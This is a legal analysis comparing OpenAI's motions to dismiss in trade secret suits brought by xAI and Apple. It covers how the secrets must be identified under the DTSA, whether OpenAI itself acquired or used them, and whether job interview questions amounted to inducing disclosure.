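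According to Proskauer's *9th Circuit Clarifies DTSA Trade Secret Disclosure Requirements*, Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, had accused Ruifeng of taking its customer and vendor databases and marketing plans, among other things. The trial judge ordered Quintara to identify its secrets before discovery. Quintara did so and later added more detail, but Ruifeng still asked the judge to strike the alleged secrets from the case. The judge acknowledged that state procedure did not govern but applied the California standard anyway and struck all but two, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Apply California's Reasonable Particularity Requirement*. Quintara then lost at trial and appealed.

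The Ninth Circuit reversed the order striking the secrets. It held that the DTSA does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity at the start of discovery. The plaintiff must eventually identify them with "sufficient particularity", but whether it has is a question of fact for summary judgment or trial.

Lawyers disagree about how much this decision helps a plaintiff facing a motion to dismiss. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Pleading Standard for DTSA Claims* applies it to the pleading stage, as Apple does. Main and Lambert (2025), in *9th Circ.'s Trade Secrets Ruling Is A Win For DTSA Plaintiffs*, wrote more cautiously that the question is "usually" one for summary judgment or trial. IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025) is less favorable to Apple. It states that a DTSA plaintiff must still separate its secrets from general knowledge in the trade,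 even before discovery.

The cautious readings fit the case better. Ruifeng moved to strike under Rule 12(f), not to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6), so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide what a complaint must contain. *Twombly* and *Iqbal* still govern that. If a plaintiff pleaded only that a competitor took its "proprietary processes," a judge could dismiss the claim as a mere label without contradicting *Quintara*. But *Quintara* makes it hard for a judge to dismiss a claim that describes a real document or process merely because a fuller description would be useful. *InteliClear* doesn't help OpenAI much either, since it concerned a later stage of litigation and the plaintiff won.

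According to Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025), the Ninth Circuit called it a "delicate problem" to decide when a plaintiff must identify its secret and how precisely, and stressed that trial judges can manage the disclosure. Judge Davila can therefore deny OpenAI's motion and still order Apple to give OpenAI a confidential list of its secrets before Apple gets much discovery.

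That possibility weakens Apple's other argument, that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would amount to publishing them. Apple can't print the steps of its metal-finishing process in a complaint, but it could have asked to file a fuller version under seal or given a little more public detail, such as the kind of product the process is for, without revealing anything useful.

Apple did not bring a CUTSA claim, which trade secrets lawyer James Gale called "a strategic decision" in Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* (2026). He suggested that Apple may have been trying to avoid California's specificity requirement. xAI also left out a CUTSA claim in its original complaint, filed six weeks after *Quintara*.

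### Apple's testing methods as an example

Apple's testing category contains some of the complaint's most general language and one of its most specific examples. Apple claims trade secrets in testing data, performance evaluations, trend analyses, failure analyses and methods for weighing performance against cost. Any large electronics manufacturer has all of these. Without the specific example, this would be the sort of list that the Ninth Circuit called inadequate in *InteliClear*.

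But Apple then describes the circuit-board presentation that Liu allegedly downloaded. Besides matching equipment to faults, the presentation covers the manufacturing process, the testing workflow, and the test data Apple collects and how to interpret it, with photographs and analysis.

OpenAI's best response is that Apple has identified a document but no specific trade secret in it. Apple doesn't say which of the findings are its own, and much of a presentation on testing circuit boards is likely to be common knowledge among electrical engineers. Companies that sell testing equipment also advertise what their machines can detect. A "confidential" label doesn't prove that the information is secret, because companies often put that label on information their competitors already know.

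Apple can answer that OpenAI knows which kind of information is in dispute. Without that information, a company making its first device would have to test repeatedly to match particular machines to particular faults. Apple pleads that this knowledge reflects years of experience and that competitors can't get it legitimately. Judge Davila has to accept plausible allegations as true, and these are plausible.

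Apple has the stronger argument on this point, at least against Liu. It describes the information, explains its value and alleges that he downloaded it without permission, which are the three things OpenAI says it must allege. Its argument against OpenAI is weaker because it doesn't trace the presentation beyond Liu. The metal-finishing process is more useful against the company, because Apple alleges that OpenAI received the results. But Apple describes that secret in less detail, without naming the metal, the finish or any step in the process.

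Apple's DTSA claim against a defendant survives if Apple adequately identifies even one trade secret and plausibly alleges that the defendant misappropriated it. Judge Davila could therefore find the coordination claim far too broad and still let Apple proceed on the presentation or the metal finishing.

### Whether OpenAI used the argument against xAI

OpenAI's October 2025 motion against xAI has no separate argument about identification. OpenAI cited *InteliClear* only for the elements of a DTSA claim and did not cite *Quintara*, which was then seven weeks old. It said xAI had to plead reasonable measures but did not argue that xAI had failed to do so.

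OpenAI came closest to arguing that xAI had not identified a trade secret when it responded to the claim about the interview presentation that Li allegedly gave. It complained that xAI did not say which trade secrets the presentation contained and had elsewhere described the contents as merely confidential. It used these points mainly to argue that it had not acquired any secrets from Li and had no reason to know that he was revealing them. OpenAI also touched on what can count as a secret when it argued that the finance executive's "secret sauce" remark was about people, rather than business plans or deployment strategies, which might qualify for protection.

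The difference between confidential information and trade secrets also matters in Apple's case. Apple pairs the two terms throughout its complaint and pleads that anything outside the statutory definition of a trade secret is still confidential under its employee agreements. When OpenAI published Liu's text messages, it blacked out what it called "Apple confidential information", but it did not thereby admit that the messages contained trade secrets.

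OpenAI had less reason to argue against xAI than against Apple that the plaintiff had not identified a trade secret. The most important item in the xAI case was Grok's source code, whose files an expert can open and compare. OpenAI also had a stronger argument, because xAI could not show that OpenAI had ever received the code.

The argument may not be entirely new, because OpenAI filed two more motions against xAI after October 2025 and could have raised identification in either. If it did, the point does not seem to have decided the outcome. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI's claims failed for lack of facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft. Moreno similarly attributed the June order to xAI's failure to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its information.

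Apple could also recover from a loss on identification more easily than xAI could from its defeat. xAI needed facts from inside OpenAI, but Apple already knows its own secrets. If Judge Davila wants more detail, Apple can supply it in an amended complaint, under seal where necessary. The identification argument therefore gives OpenAI little basis for the dismissal with prejudice it requested in its August 26 reply.

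## Whether OpenAI itself obtained or used the secrets

Even if Judge Davila finds that Apple has described real trade secrets, Apple still has to allege facts that connect OpenAI to them. xAI had alleged in detail that two engineers copied its source code, but Judge Lin dismissed the case in February because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI received the code, used it or got anyone to steal it.

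### Taking, receiving and using

A complaint about a departing employee can allege that the employee took files, that the new employer received them, and that the new employer used them. Proving that the employee took the files does not prove that the new employer received or used them. Some people keep old files as samples of their work, or because they never cleaned out a laptop. Others plan to use the files in their next job but then decide not to. The new employer may not know that the employee has the files.

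An employer can also receive a secret without using it, or use one without receiving the file. If Ruiz's manager at Halden, the imaginary battery maker, reads Northgate's coating recipe and decides Halden's own is better, Halden has received the secret but isn't using it. If Ruiz keeps the file at home and sets Halden's ovens to Northgate's temperature, Halden is using the secret even though nobody else there has seen the recipe.

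Under the DTSA, either receiving or using a trade secret can be misappropriation, so an employer that knowingly accepts a stolen file has misappropriated it even if its engineers never open it.

Knowledge is often hard to prove, because the employer usually gets the secret from someone else. In the October 2025 motion, OpenAI relied on a rule from *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi*, a 2020 decision in the same district. Under that rule, the employer must have known, or had reason to know, both that the information was a trade secret and that the person supplying it had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidentiality.

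### OpenAI's argument against xAI

OpenAI mainly argued in October 2025 that xAI describes bad conduct by its own former employees but always "stops short" of alleging that any secret reached OpenAI. OpenAI addressed the employees one at a time.

On the allegations about Li, OpenAI focused on the recruiter's cloud storage link. xAI had not even alleged that the folder would have let him upload anything. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "create the impression of a transfer" without alleging one. This was a good argument, because xAI would surely have included any sign that the code went to OpenAI's folder.

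Li's alleged interview presentation was harder for OpenAI to dismiss, because xAI did claim that he revealed secrets in it. OpenAI answered that xAI had not identified the person who saw the presentation or alleged that that person had the expertise to recognize confidential material. It also argued that an employer has no reason to think a job candidate is revealing something he shouldn't. This second argument goes too far, because a company interviewing an engineer from a direct competitor has an obvious reason to be careful, which is why some employers tell candidates not to disclose confidential information. But xAI still had to say what should have alerted OpenAI. OpenAI cited *Carr v. AutoNation* (2018), in which a judge dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had not explained how the defendant would have known that another company's possession of a business plan was wrongful.

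OpenAI also called xAI's account contradictory because xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation. That allegation doesn't contradict xAI's claim, since an employer could receive some secrets and want better ones.

Fraiture had allegedly deleted the code before he started work. OpenAI compared him with the employee in *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), who had allegedly downloaded thousands of his employer's files, erased the evidence and returned nothing before he joined a competitor. The competitor would not confirm that it had screened him. The judge still dismissed the claim against the competitor, because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the employee took, used or disclosed its secrets after he changed jobs.

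OpenAI argued of the finance executive and the five other employees that "Mere access is not misuse." It cited *Carl Zeiss Meditec v. Topcon* (2019), in which a judge held that hiring people who know a competitor's secrets does not show misappropriation. It also cited *Valeo v. Nvidia* (2025), in which the judge would not infer that an employee would inevitably disclose secrets, even though the employee had taken one of his old employer's documents.

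### *Flexport v. Freightmate*

OpenAI emphasized *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, which Judge Lin herself had decided on July 10, 2025. Flexport, a freight company, alleged that a former employee had kept its trade secrets and was using them at Freightmate, a competitor. Judge Lin found the allegations of use sufficient for a claim that Freightmate was responsible for the employee's actions.

Retaining files would probably not have been enough, so OpenAI stressed the other allegations in Flexport's complaint. According to OpenAI, Flexport alleged that the secrets "remain in the hands" of the defendants and that Freightmate had used them to launch competing products and build partnerships at an "incredible" speed. Judge Lin noted that Freightmate had launched a product with functions similar to those of the allegedly stolen source code.

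The product was probably the most important of these facts. Outsiders can observe that a new product does what the stolen code did, and a judge can reasonably infer from this that the code was used. Without such a fact, a judge can disregard the allegation that a competitor "used, and continues to use" the secrets as a conclusion. xAI pointed to nothing similar in ChatGPT. *Flexport* therefore helped OpenAI by showing what xAI's complaint lacked, even though the plaintiff in that case had won.

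### The February order

The hearing on February 3, 2026, did not change Judge Lin's tentative view that OpenAI should win. By then, according to Beck Reed Riden, xAI had added allegations focused on OpenAI's knowledge and intent, including a claim that OpenAI had targeted people with access to Grok's source code and data center infrastructure. That claim added little, because the engineers who know most about building an AI model also have access to its code. xAI also argued that it could not know what OpenAI had told its recruits until it had discovery.

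Judge Lin rejected both answers on February 24. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). She found no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal secrets, or that they had used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. xAI had instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit*).

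xAI's best evidence against OpenAI was a pattern. Several employees had left together, they had talked to the same recruiter over Signal, and some had downloaded xAI's material while they were negotiating their job offers. Judge Lin considered these facts together and drew reasonable inferences in xAI's favor, according to Tishler, but still did not find it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged or directed the thefts. The allegations about the individual employees had different gaps:

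- Li: xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the code he took or made his job conditional on handing it over, and he never started work there.
- Fraiture: xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received his files or made his job depend on them either. He had allegedly deleted them before his first day.
- The finance executive: xAI alleged that he knew about its data centers and took a related job, but it gave no facts showing that he used stolen secrets in that job.
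- The two employees who kept work chats: xAI did not identify OpenAI as the third party that received their information.
- The employee who tried to open a data center document: The attempt failed, so the employee obtained nothing from it.

The order is convincing on receipt and use, since xAI did not allege that OpenAI received or used the source code. Inducement was a closer question. When an engineer copies his employer's code in the same week that a competitor is recruiting him, there is an obvious suspicion that the competitor encouraged it. But he could have done it on his own initiative, and xAI had no message or condition of employment suggesting that OpenAI had prompted him.

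Judge Lin decided only that xAI had not alleged enough. She did not find that OpenAI had never possessed the code. She also did not have to consider how to trace stolen code inside an AI system, which Beck Reed Riden expected to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. Some coverage made the ruling sound broader. Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, wrote that xAI had failed to provide evidence of misconduct.

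Tishler listed the kinds of facts that could have saved xAI's case: a recruiter explicitly telling candidates to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on delivering secrets, or signs of xAI's information in OpenAI's products or internal systems. Apple's complaint alleges a version of the first.

### The same argument against Apple

In the August 2026 motion, OpenAI argued that Apple "has failed to allege conduct that plausibly supports a claim of misappropriation", 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that it "has no use, need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and is building something "entirely new", according to Reuters. The statement about having no use for the secrets may be true, but it only contradicts Apple's allegations, so it can't help OpenAI win this motion. OpenAI separated its denials from its legal argument more carefully in the xAI case, where it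 said that Li's presentation had never happened, then explained why xAI should lose even if it had.

OpenAI's August 26 reply is closer to its argument against xAI. OpenAI accused Apple of asking Judge Davila to "infer essential facts that are not alleged", 9to5Mac reported, and listed examples where Apple had described one event and assumed that another followed. The table compares those points with the ones OpenAI made in October 2025.

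| Subject | OpenAI's argument against xAI | OpenAI's argument against Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Files copied during recruitment | Li put the code in his own account, not OpenAI's | Apple assumes that a candidate who downloaded files disclosed them in the interview |
| What interviewers learned | xAI did not identify the secrets in Li's presentation or who saw it | A question about a project "becomes assumed receipt" of a secret |
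| One person's conduct | Former employees' bad acts do not show that OpenAI did anything | Allegations about one person "somehow become acquisition or use by another" |

OpenAI's reasoning is the same in both cases, though a different law firm words it differently. OpenAI breaks the plaintiff's story into steps and looks for one that is missing. In xAI's case, it could concede for the sake of argument that Li and Fraiture had stolen the code. It has to find more missing steps in Apple's case because Liu and Tan are also defendants, so its lawyers must also argue that neither did anything unlawful.

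OpenAI's answer to the metal-finishing allegation had no equivalent in the October 2025 motion. According to iClarified, OpenAI says the claim about misleading Apple's partner amounts to an accusation of fraud and does not meet Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. That rule requires a plaintiff to describe a fraud in detail, which normally includes who made the false statement, when and to whom. Apple's complaint doesn't identify the speaker or give a date.

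The objection could remove the alleged deception from the case without defeating the whole allegation. In *Vess v. Ciba-Geigy* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that when fraud is not essential to a claim, a judge should set aside the poorly pleaded fraud and consider what remains. Apple would still allege that OpenAI had the partner perform a secret process, and that Tan and other former Apple executives knew the partner was not allowed to perform it for anyone but Apple. Apple separately accuses OpenAI of inducing its partners to breach their confidentiality obligations, which is an improper means under the DTSA even if nobody lied.

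### Apple's answer

Apple says it does allege that people working for OpenAI at the time acquired and used its secrets. In its complaint, Apple (2026) alleged that Liu acquired its secrets "while working for OpenAI" by getting into its network storage and through his continuing contact with Peng. It also alleged that OpenAI's interviewers, including Tan, used Apple's internal project names to "ask about and receive" more secrets.

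Apple does allege receipt, though only in general terms and without reporting what a candidate told Tan, so OpenAI isn't quite right if it means that Apple never alleges it. The companies disagree about whether the surrounding facts make receipt a reasonable inference. In its opposition, Apple pointed to the candidate who had downloaded files hours before Tan asked about the same project. According to 9to5Mac, Apple argued that the inference that Tan "solicited and obtained" its confidential information "belongs to Apple" at this stage.

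Apple is right about this example. People usually answer questions in job interviews, particularly questions they have just prepared for. The candidate might have refused to answer, but a judge does not have to assume the less likely possibility in the defendant's favor. The example of the candidate who "fumbled" Tan's questions is less helpful. It suggests that Tan asked for a secret but may not have learned much.

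Apple has a much stronger case than xAI on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could argue that whoever watched Li's presentation might not have recognized xAI's secrets. It can't easily argue the same about Tan, a former Apple vice president who allegedly asked about unannounced products by their code names. If he did, he had reason to know that the answers were secret and that Apple had not agreed to share them.

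Apple's February 2026 letter might have given OpenAI another warning. Emails that OpenAI published show that an Apple lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel on February 23, with a subject line about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. Liu had allegedly begun his downloads two weeks earlier and continued for several weeks. But OpenAI says Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations then, and Apple does not cite the letter as a reason for saying that OpenAI knew. A general warning about former employees wouldn't necessarily have alerted OpenAI to what Liu was doing.

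Apple's case is weakest where it treats OpenAI and io as interchangeable. It accuses both of misappropriation in the same words, including "obtaining and/or maintaining unauthorized access to Apple's confidential systems". The person who allegedly had that access, Liu, joined OpenAI in January 2026, months after OpenAI announced that it was buying io, and Apple does not allege that he ever worked for io. Apple does allege that OpenAI controlled io and that the two were effectively one business. That is a reason to hold io responsible for OpenAI's conduct, but it does not show that io acquired Liu's files. OpenAI's objection that Apple attributes one person's acts to another is fair on this point.

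### How far the February reasoning applies to Apple

OpenAI's best precedent may be Judge Davila's own decision in Apple's suit against Rivos, a chip startup that had hired Apple engineers. Rivos (2022) moved to dismiss, arguing, as OpenAI does now, that Apple had failed to state a valid claim. In his 2023 ruling, Judge Davila wrote that a former employee's "mere possession" of Apple's information did not support an inference that he had disclosed or used it in his job at Rivos. OpenAI quoted that passage against xAI, and it fits the allegations about Liu fairly well, because Apple can show which files he downloaded but not what he did with them at work.

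Apple also lacks evidence of use, much as xAI did. Flexport could point to a competing product, but OpenAI had not released a device when Apple sued. Apple says OpenAI had completed its first prototypes by November 2025. That was two months before Liu arrived and about three months before he allegedly got into Apple's storage, so those prototypes can't show that OpenAI used the files he downloaded. For now, Apple's claim that OpenAI used those files in its hardware is mostly a suspicion. Apple may find better evidence once OpenAI sells a device, since engineers can take one apart much more easily than they can trace stolen code in an AI model.

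Apple also wants discovery to fill some gaps, as xAI did. It says discovery will expose misappropriation "many times greater" than its examples. Judge Lin rejected that approach in March. If Judge Davila takes the same view, he will decide the motion on Apple's examples alone.

Those examples are different enough from xAI's that the February order shouldn't decide Apple's case. Judge Lin's main objection was that xAI had described what employees did before they joined OpenAI, but nothing that OpenAI itself did. Liu allegedly took Apple's files after joining OpenAI, while he was developing its hardware. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the alleged theft ended before his job began, though whether it is liable depends on the rules for employers. Tan's alleged conduct is even closer to the company's own, because he was interviewing candidates as OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and hiring is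 company business.

Apple also cites the kind of instruction that Tishler said was missing from xAI's case. It quotes OpenAI asking candidates to bring "CAD/design artifacts" and "prototypes" from their recent work. In June, Judge Lin held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, so OpenAI can defend some of its questions as ordinary recruiting. A request for a prototype is harder to defend that way, because a prototype of an unreleased product normally belongs to the employer and the candidate has no right to take it to a competitor.

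The metal-finishing allegation is Apple's best answer to the February order because it doesn't depend on what Liu did with his files or what a candidate said to Tan. OpenAI might argue that receiving a finished product is different from using the secret behind it. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court rejected a claim against Intel for running software that another company had allegedly made with stolen source code. The court compared running the software to eating a pie, which doesn't involve using the recipe.

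That comparison would help OpenAI if it had bought metal parts without knowing how the supplier made them. Apple alleges that OpenAI went to a company that already worked for Apple and had it perform Apple's process, and that the executives involved knew the work was off limits. OpenAI may never have learned the steps, which makes it harder to say that it acquired the secret. But a company that orders a supplier to make its products with a competitor's secret process is itself using that process.

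## Recruiting and job interviews as alleged inducement

The DTSA lists inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy as an improper means, and xAI and Apple both cited job interviews to support claims of inducement. OpenAI responded to both that it was hiring in the usual way, and Judge Lin agreed in the xAI case in June 2026.

### When a question becomes a request for a secret

The DTSA does not define inducement. In ordinary use, the word means getting someone to do something by persuasion or reward, which implies that the persuader wants that result. An employer that asks an innocent question and gets an answer containing a trade secret has not induced the disclosure, though it may still be liable if it realizes the information is a trade secret and uses it.

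Inducement is hard to judge in interviews because they are meant to find out what a candidate knows, and an experienced engineer learned much of that from an employer. A sensible test is whether the candidate could answer fully without breaking a promise to that employer and, if not, whether the interviewer had reason to know this. The table applies the first part of the test to Ruiz, the imaginary engineer from Northgate, as she interviews at Halden.

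| Halden's request | Can Ruiz comply without breaking her duty? | Closest allegation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell us about your past work." | Yes, by describing her role and skills | xAI: OpenAI asked Li about past projects |
| "Prepare slides on a hard problem you solved." | Usually, if she leaves out secret details | Apple: the "Technical Deep Dive" |
| "How did you choose your vendors?" | In general terms, but not with confidential names or prices | Apple: questions about "Vendor selection" |
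| "Bring a part you worked on." | Yes if the part is on sale, no if it is an unreleased prototype | Apple: "show and tell" |
| "What's the plan for Falcon?" (the code name of an unannounced battery) | No | Apple: Tan's question about an unannounced product |
| "Bring the design file." | No, unless Northgate has published it | Apple: the request for "CAD/design artifacts" |
| "Send us the recipe and the job is yours." | No | xAI: OpenAI told or paid recruits to steal, with no supporting facts |

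The interviewer's identity matters too. A recruiter who asks about Falcon because the name appears on Ruiz's résumé may not know that it is secret, but a former Northgate vice president would. If Halden tells candidates in writing to leave out confidential information, its request for slides looks like a test of skill. The same instruction would do little to justify a request to bring the design file, because Ruiz couldn't obey both.

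Inducement alone does not support a claim for damages, because the company also has to allege that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret. If Halden asks for the recipe and Ruiz refuses, Halden has behaved badly but has not acquired anything. Attempted theft of a trade secret is still a federal crime, and a judge can forbid a threatened misappropriation.

### xAI's last attempt

After the February order, xAI needed facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. It looked for them in Li's recruitment.

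xAI first tried to establish a motive. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the amended complaint said OpenAI knew that its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. OpenAI was also allegedly "lagging" in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and in post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. Li understood both. xAI's theory was that OpenAI questioned him about his work to get the secrets behind Grok 4.

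This motive doesn't help xAI's case much, because a company that has fallen behind in reinforcement learning also has an obvious lawful reason to hire a specialist in it. Apple's complaint has a similar weakness. It alleges that OpenAI took "unlawful shortcuts" because it was under "mounting pressure" to deliver its first device, but the same pressure would explain why OpenAI hired hundreds of experienced hardware people.

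xAI also relied on a slide deck that Li had created. The first slide included the words "confidential material", and an xAI employee said that later slides contained trade secrets, heise online reported. This was a more specific fact than anything xAI had offered before about the interviews. But by heise online's account, the complaint never alleged that Li used those slides while applying to OpenAI. Stempel, on the other hand, described the complaint as focusing on a presentation that Li gave during his recruitment. Both descriptions can be right if xAI alleged that Li gave a presentation but not that he showed these particular slides.

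### The June order

Judge Lin rejected the inducement theory on June 15. She wrote that xAI "equates asking a candidate about their prior work experience" with encouraging him to reveal trade secrets, according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). She found that asking Li to discuss his previous work was "a routine part of the hiring process", and that assessing where he would fit best at OpenAI was routine too, although xAI had presented both as part of the alleged scheme.

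The judge wrote that ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", Bloomberg Law reported. Almost every job interview includes questions about past work, and almost every engineer who changes jobs owes a former employer some duty of confidentiality. If asking those questions were enough to make inducement plausible, a company that lost an engineer to a competitor could sue and get discovery simply because the competitor had interviewed the engineer.

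Judge Lin limited this reasoning with the words "without more". She held that a general question about past work doesn't make inducement plausible when no other fact points toward a request for secrets. She did not rule out that something said in a job interview could be inducement.

xAI also had to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was revealing secrets. Judge Lin found that the label on the first slide would not have been enough even if Li had shown it. As heise online explained, "confidential material" could have referred to the nondisclosure agreement that Li signed when he applied to OpenAI. It could also have meant internal xAI information that was sensitive but not a trade secret.

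This is the least convincing part of the reported reasoning. When an engineer from a competitor shows a slide marked confidential and then describes his work there, a viewer would naturally suspect that the information belongs to the competitor. Judge Lin was supposed to draw reasonable inferences in xAI's favor, and this seems like one of them. But it would not have saved the complaint if xAI never alleged that OpenAI saw the slides, because the marking could give OpenAI reason to know the information was xAI's only if OpenAI saw it.

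heise online reports another ground. Even if OpenAI knew that Li had obtained secrets unlawfully and was making them available, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or disclosed them. Read literally, that account could suggest that a company may knowingly accept stolen secrets as long as it does nothing with them, which would contradict the DTSA's ban on knowing acquisition. The better reading is that xAI alleged an offer of secrets but did not allege that OpenAI took it up.

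### Why she refused another amendment

xAI asked for a chance to file again in six months. It hoped that its separate suit against Li would by then have produced evidence against OpenAI. Judge Lin had refused a similar pause in March, and she gave essentially the same answer in June: xAI should have gathered its evidence before suing.

She called further proceedings "futile". In *Foman v. Davis* (1962), the Supreme Court listed futility among the reasons for refusing leave to amend, along with a plaintiff's repeated failure to fix earlier faults. Both reasons fit here, because xAI had known since February which facts it lacked and was now proposing to look for them rather than offering any. The refusal is still harsh in one respect, because OpenAI and Li held most of the facts xAI needed. Federal rules let a judge reopen a final judgment for newly discovered evidence, but generally only within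 a year.

xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, as MLex reported that month. The Ninth Circuit reviews a dismissal like this without deferring to the trial judge, so xAI can reargue what the slide deck and the interview questions imply. Its best argument is probably that Judge Lin read the "confidential material" label too generously to OpenAI. It will have more trouble with the gap between the deck and the interview, which no generous reading of the label can fill.

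The appeal could also affect Apple's case. Judge Davila doesn't have to follow the June order, because trial judges don't bind each other, even in the same district, but he would have to follow a published Ninth Circuit decision. If the Ninth Circuit holds that a competitor's questions to a job candidate can support an inference of inducement, that would help Apple more than xAI, because Apple alleges more pointed questions.

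### "Ordinary job interviews"

OpenAI's argument against Apple is much like the June order. OpenAI says Apple is trying to cast "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The article doesn't say which filing the phrase comes from, but it goes on to quote an October court filing by OpenAI, so the source may be that filing rather than the August 2026 motion.

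The August 2026 motion makes the same point. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Tan followed industrywide recruiting standards when he interviewed Apple employees, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Neither that article nor iClarified's summary of OpenAI's August 26 reply mentions the June order, so it is unclear whether OpenAI cited the order in either brief. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple's trade-secrets case thrown out* predicted that OpenAI would be keen to invoke its victory over xAI. OpenAI had good reason to, since the order came from the same district and rejected a claim about OpenAI's own interviews.

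Some of the conduct Apple alleges is ordinary in hiring. Employers often ask engineers for a technical presentation, and "slides (required)" is a normal instruction. Questions about how a candidate chose components or worked with vendors test judgment, and candidates can usually explain their reasoning without naming the vendor. Apple says OpenAI wanted so much detail that candidates had to reveal confidential information, but that is a conclusion about the questions, and OpenAI can fairly ask which question required such a disclosure. If Apple had alleged only the presentations, the June order would be a strong precedent against Apple.

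### The dispute over parts

Apple's allegation about "show and tell" goes further, but its strength depends on which parts Tan wanted. According to iClarified, OpenAI says he asked for "shipped" parts, meaning parts from products already on sale, and that candidates commonly bring such parts to discuss past work, which it considers harmless. Apple replied that Tan had not asked for "parts anyone can buy" but had told an employee to bring parts she had worked on, which Apple's lawyers described as internal components from her confidential work. Apple also argued that nobody needs "show and tell" for widely available products, according to 9to5Mac.

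That last argument is weaker than it sounds. An engineer might well bring a circuit board from a phone already on the market to show the section she designed, just as an architect might bring photographs of a finished building. The board would show the interviewers nothing they couldn't see by opening the phone. She might reveal a secret by explaining why she rejected other designs, but the board itself wouldn't disclose it.

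Apple's quotations don't settle whether the parts OpenAI allegedly requested were secret. Besides batteries and boards, OpenAI allegedly asked for "piece parts" and for "housings and BGs [back glass] in different colours". The colored housings could be from products sold in any Apple store, or they could be samples of finishes that Apple tried and never released, which would reveal something valuable about Apple's plans.

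The messages that Apple quotes do not include the word "shipped." If the full messages do, and the rules about outside evidence allow Judge Davila to consider them, Apple's account of "show and tell" would be much weaker. If he can't consider them, he has only a request for parts that the employee had worked on, which a reasonable reader could take to include current projects.

OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover everything it allegedly requested. A competitor that buys a phone doesn't get the CAD files, the computer models engineers use to design and manufacture its parts. Those files may contain exact tolerances and design choices that are hard to recover from the finished parts, so they can remain secret years after the phone goes on sale. OpenAI might answer that "CAD/design artifacts" could include published drawings or a candidate's personal projects, but Apple alleges that the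 request concerned recent work at Apple.

### Where Apple's allegations differ from xAI's

The questions about unannounced products are Apple's best answer to the June order. When OpenAI asked Li about his career, he could have answered lawfully. But when Tan asks a candidate who still works at Apple about the plan for an unannounced product, using its internal code name, the candidate can lawfully do little but decline to answer. It is hard to call that a routine question about past work, since it concerns Apple's future.

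Apple also alleges that OpenAI's interview panels included former Apple employees who knew "which questions will unlock more", whereas xAI never identified the person who supposedly heard Li's presentation.

xAI inferred OpenAI's purpose from ordinary hiring steps and a slide deck, while Apple quotes messages in which candidates and OpenAI staff discussed the requests. Apple also describes several candidates rather than one. That repetition makes it harder for OpenAI to explain a pointed request as one interviewer's careless wording, though it doesn't make a lawful question unlawful.

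Apple also alleges that OpenAI coached candidates to prepare by studying confidential engineering documents and internal presentations. This would come close to the "more" that Judge Lin found missing, because the employer would be steering a candidate toward secret material before asking about it. Apple's main example is less direct, because Liu told Peng what to study and Apple doesn't say that anyone at OpenAI asked him to. Whether OpenAI is responsible for his advice depends on when an employer is liable for what an employee does.

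OpenAI fairly objects in its reply brief that Apple only assumes candidates revealed secrets, but this doesn't answer the charge of inducement. xAI failed to show that OpenAI had even asked for a secret. Against Apple, OpenAI's main remaining arguments are that some requests were innocent and that Apple hasn't alleged what resulted from the others.

### Employee mobility

OpenAI told both judges that the plaintiff was suing because it couldn't keep its staff. When OpenAI sought dismissal of xAI's suit, its lawyers wrote that xAI was "failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent", Stempel reported. In the August 2026 motion, OpenAI accused Apple of using a "baseless and pretextual" suit to make up for its failures in "retaining its employees", according to MLex. By October, OpenAI was describing Apple's suit as an effort to keep employees from leaving for a competitor.

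The personal part of OpenAI's argument changed more between the two cases. OpenAI called xAI's case part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment". That charge had some background, since a jury had ruled against Musk in May 2026 in his separate $150 billion suit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission. OpenAI had no similar history with Apple, which was still its business partner. In its public statement, OpenAI called Apple "one of the greatest companies of all time" before calling the lawsuit careless and "oddly personal".

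California law gives some support to the argument about employees. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, which dates to 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. An engineer who promises not to work for a competitor for a year can therefore usually ignore the promise. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints and struck down an agreement that barred a tax accountant from serving certain former clients for 18 months.

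The same policy limits trade secret suits. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock maker tried to keep a sales executive from working for a competitor, arguing that he would inevitably use its secrets. A California appeals court refused, reasoning that this theory would give the employer a noncompete agreement that the employee had never signed. The DTSA similarly bars a judge from using an injunction to prevent someone from taking a job, or from putting conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows.

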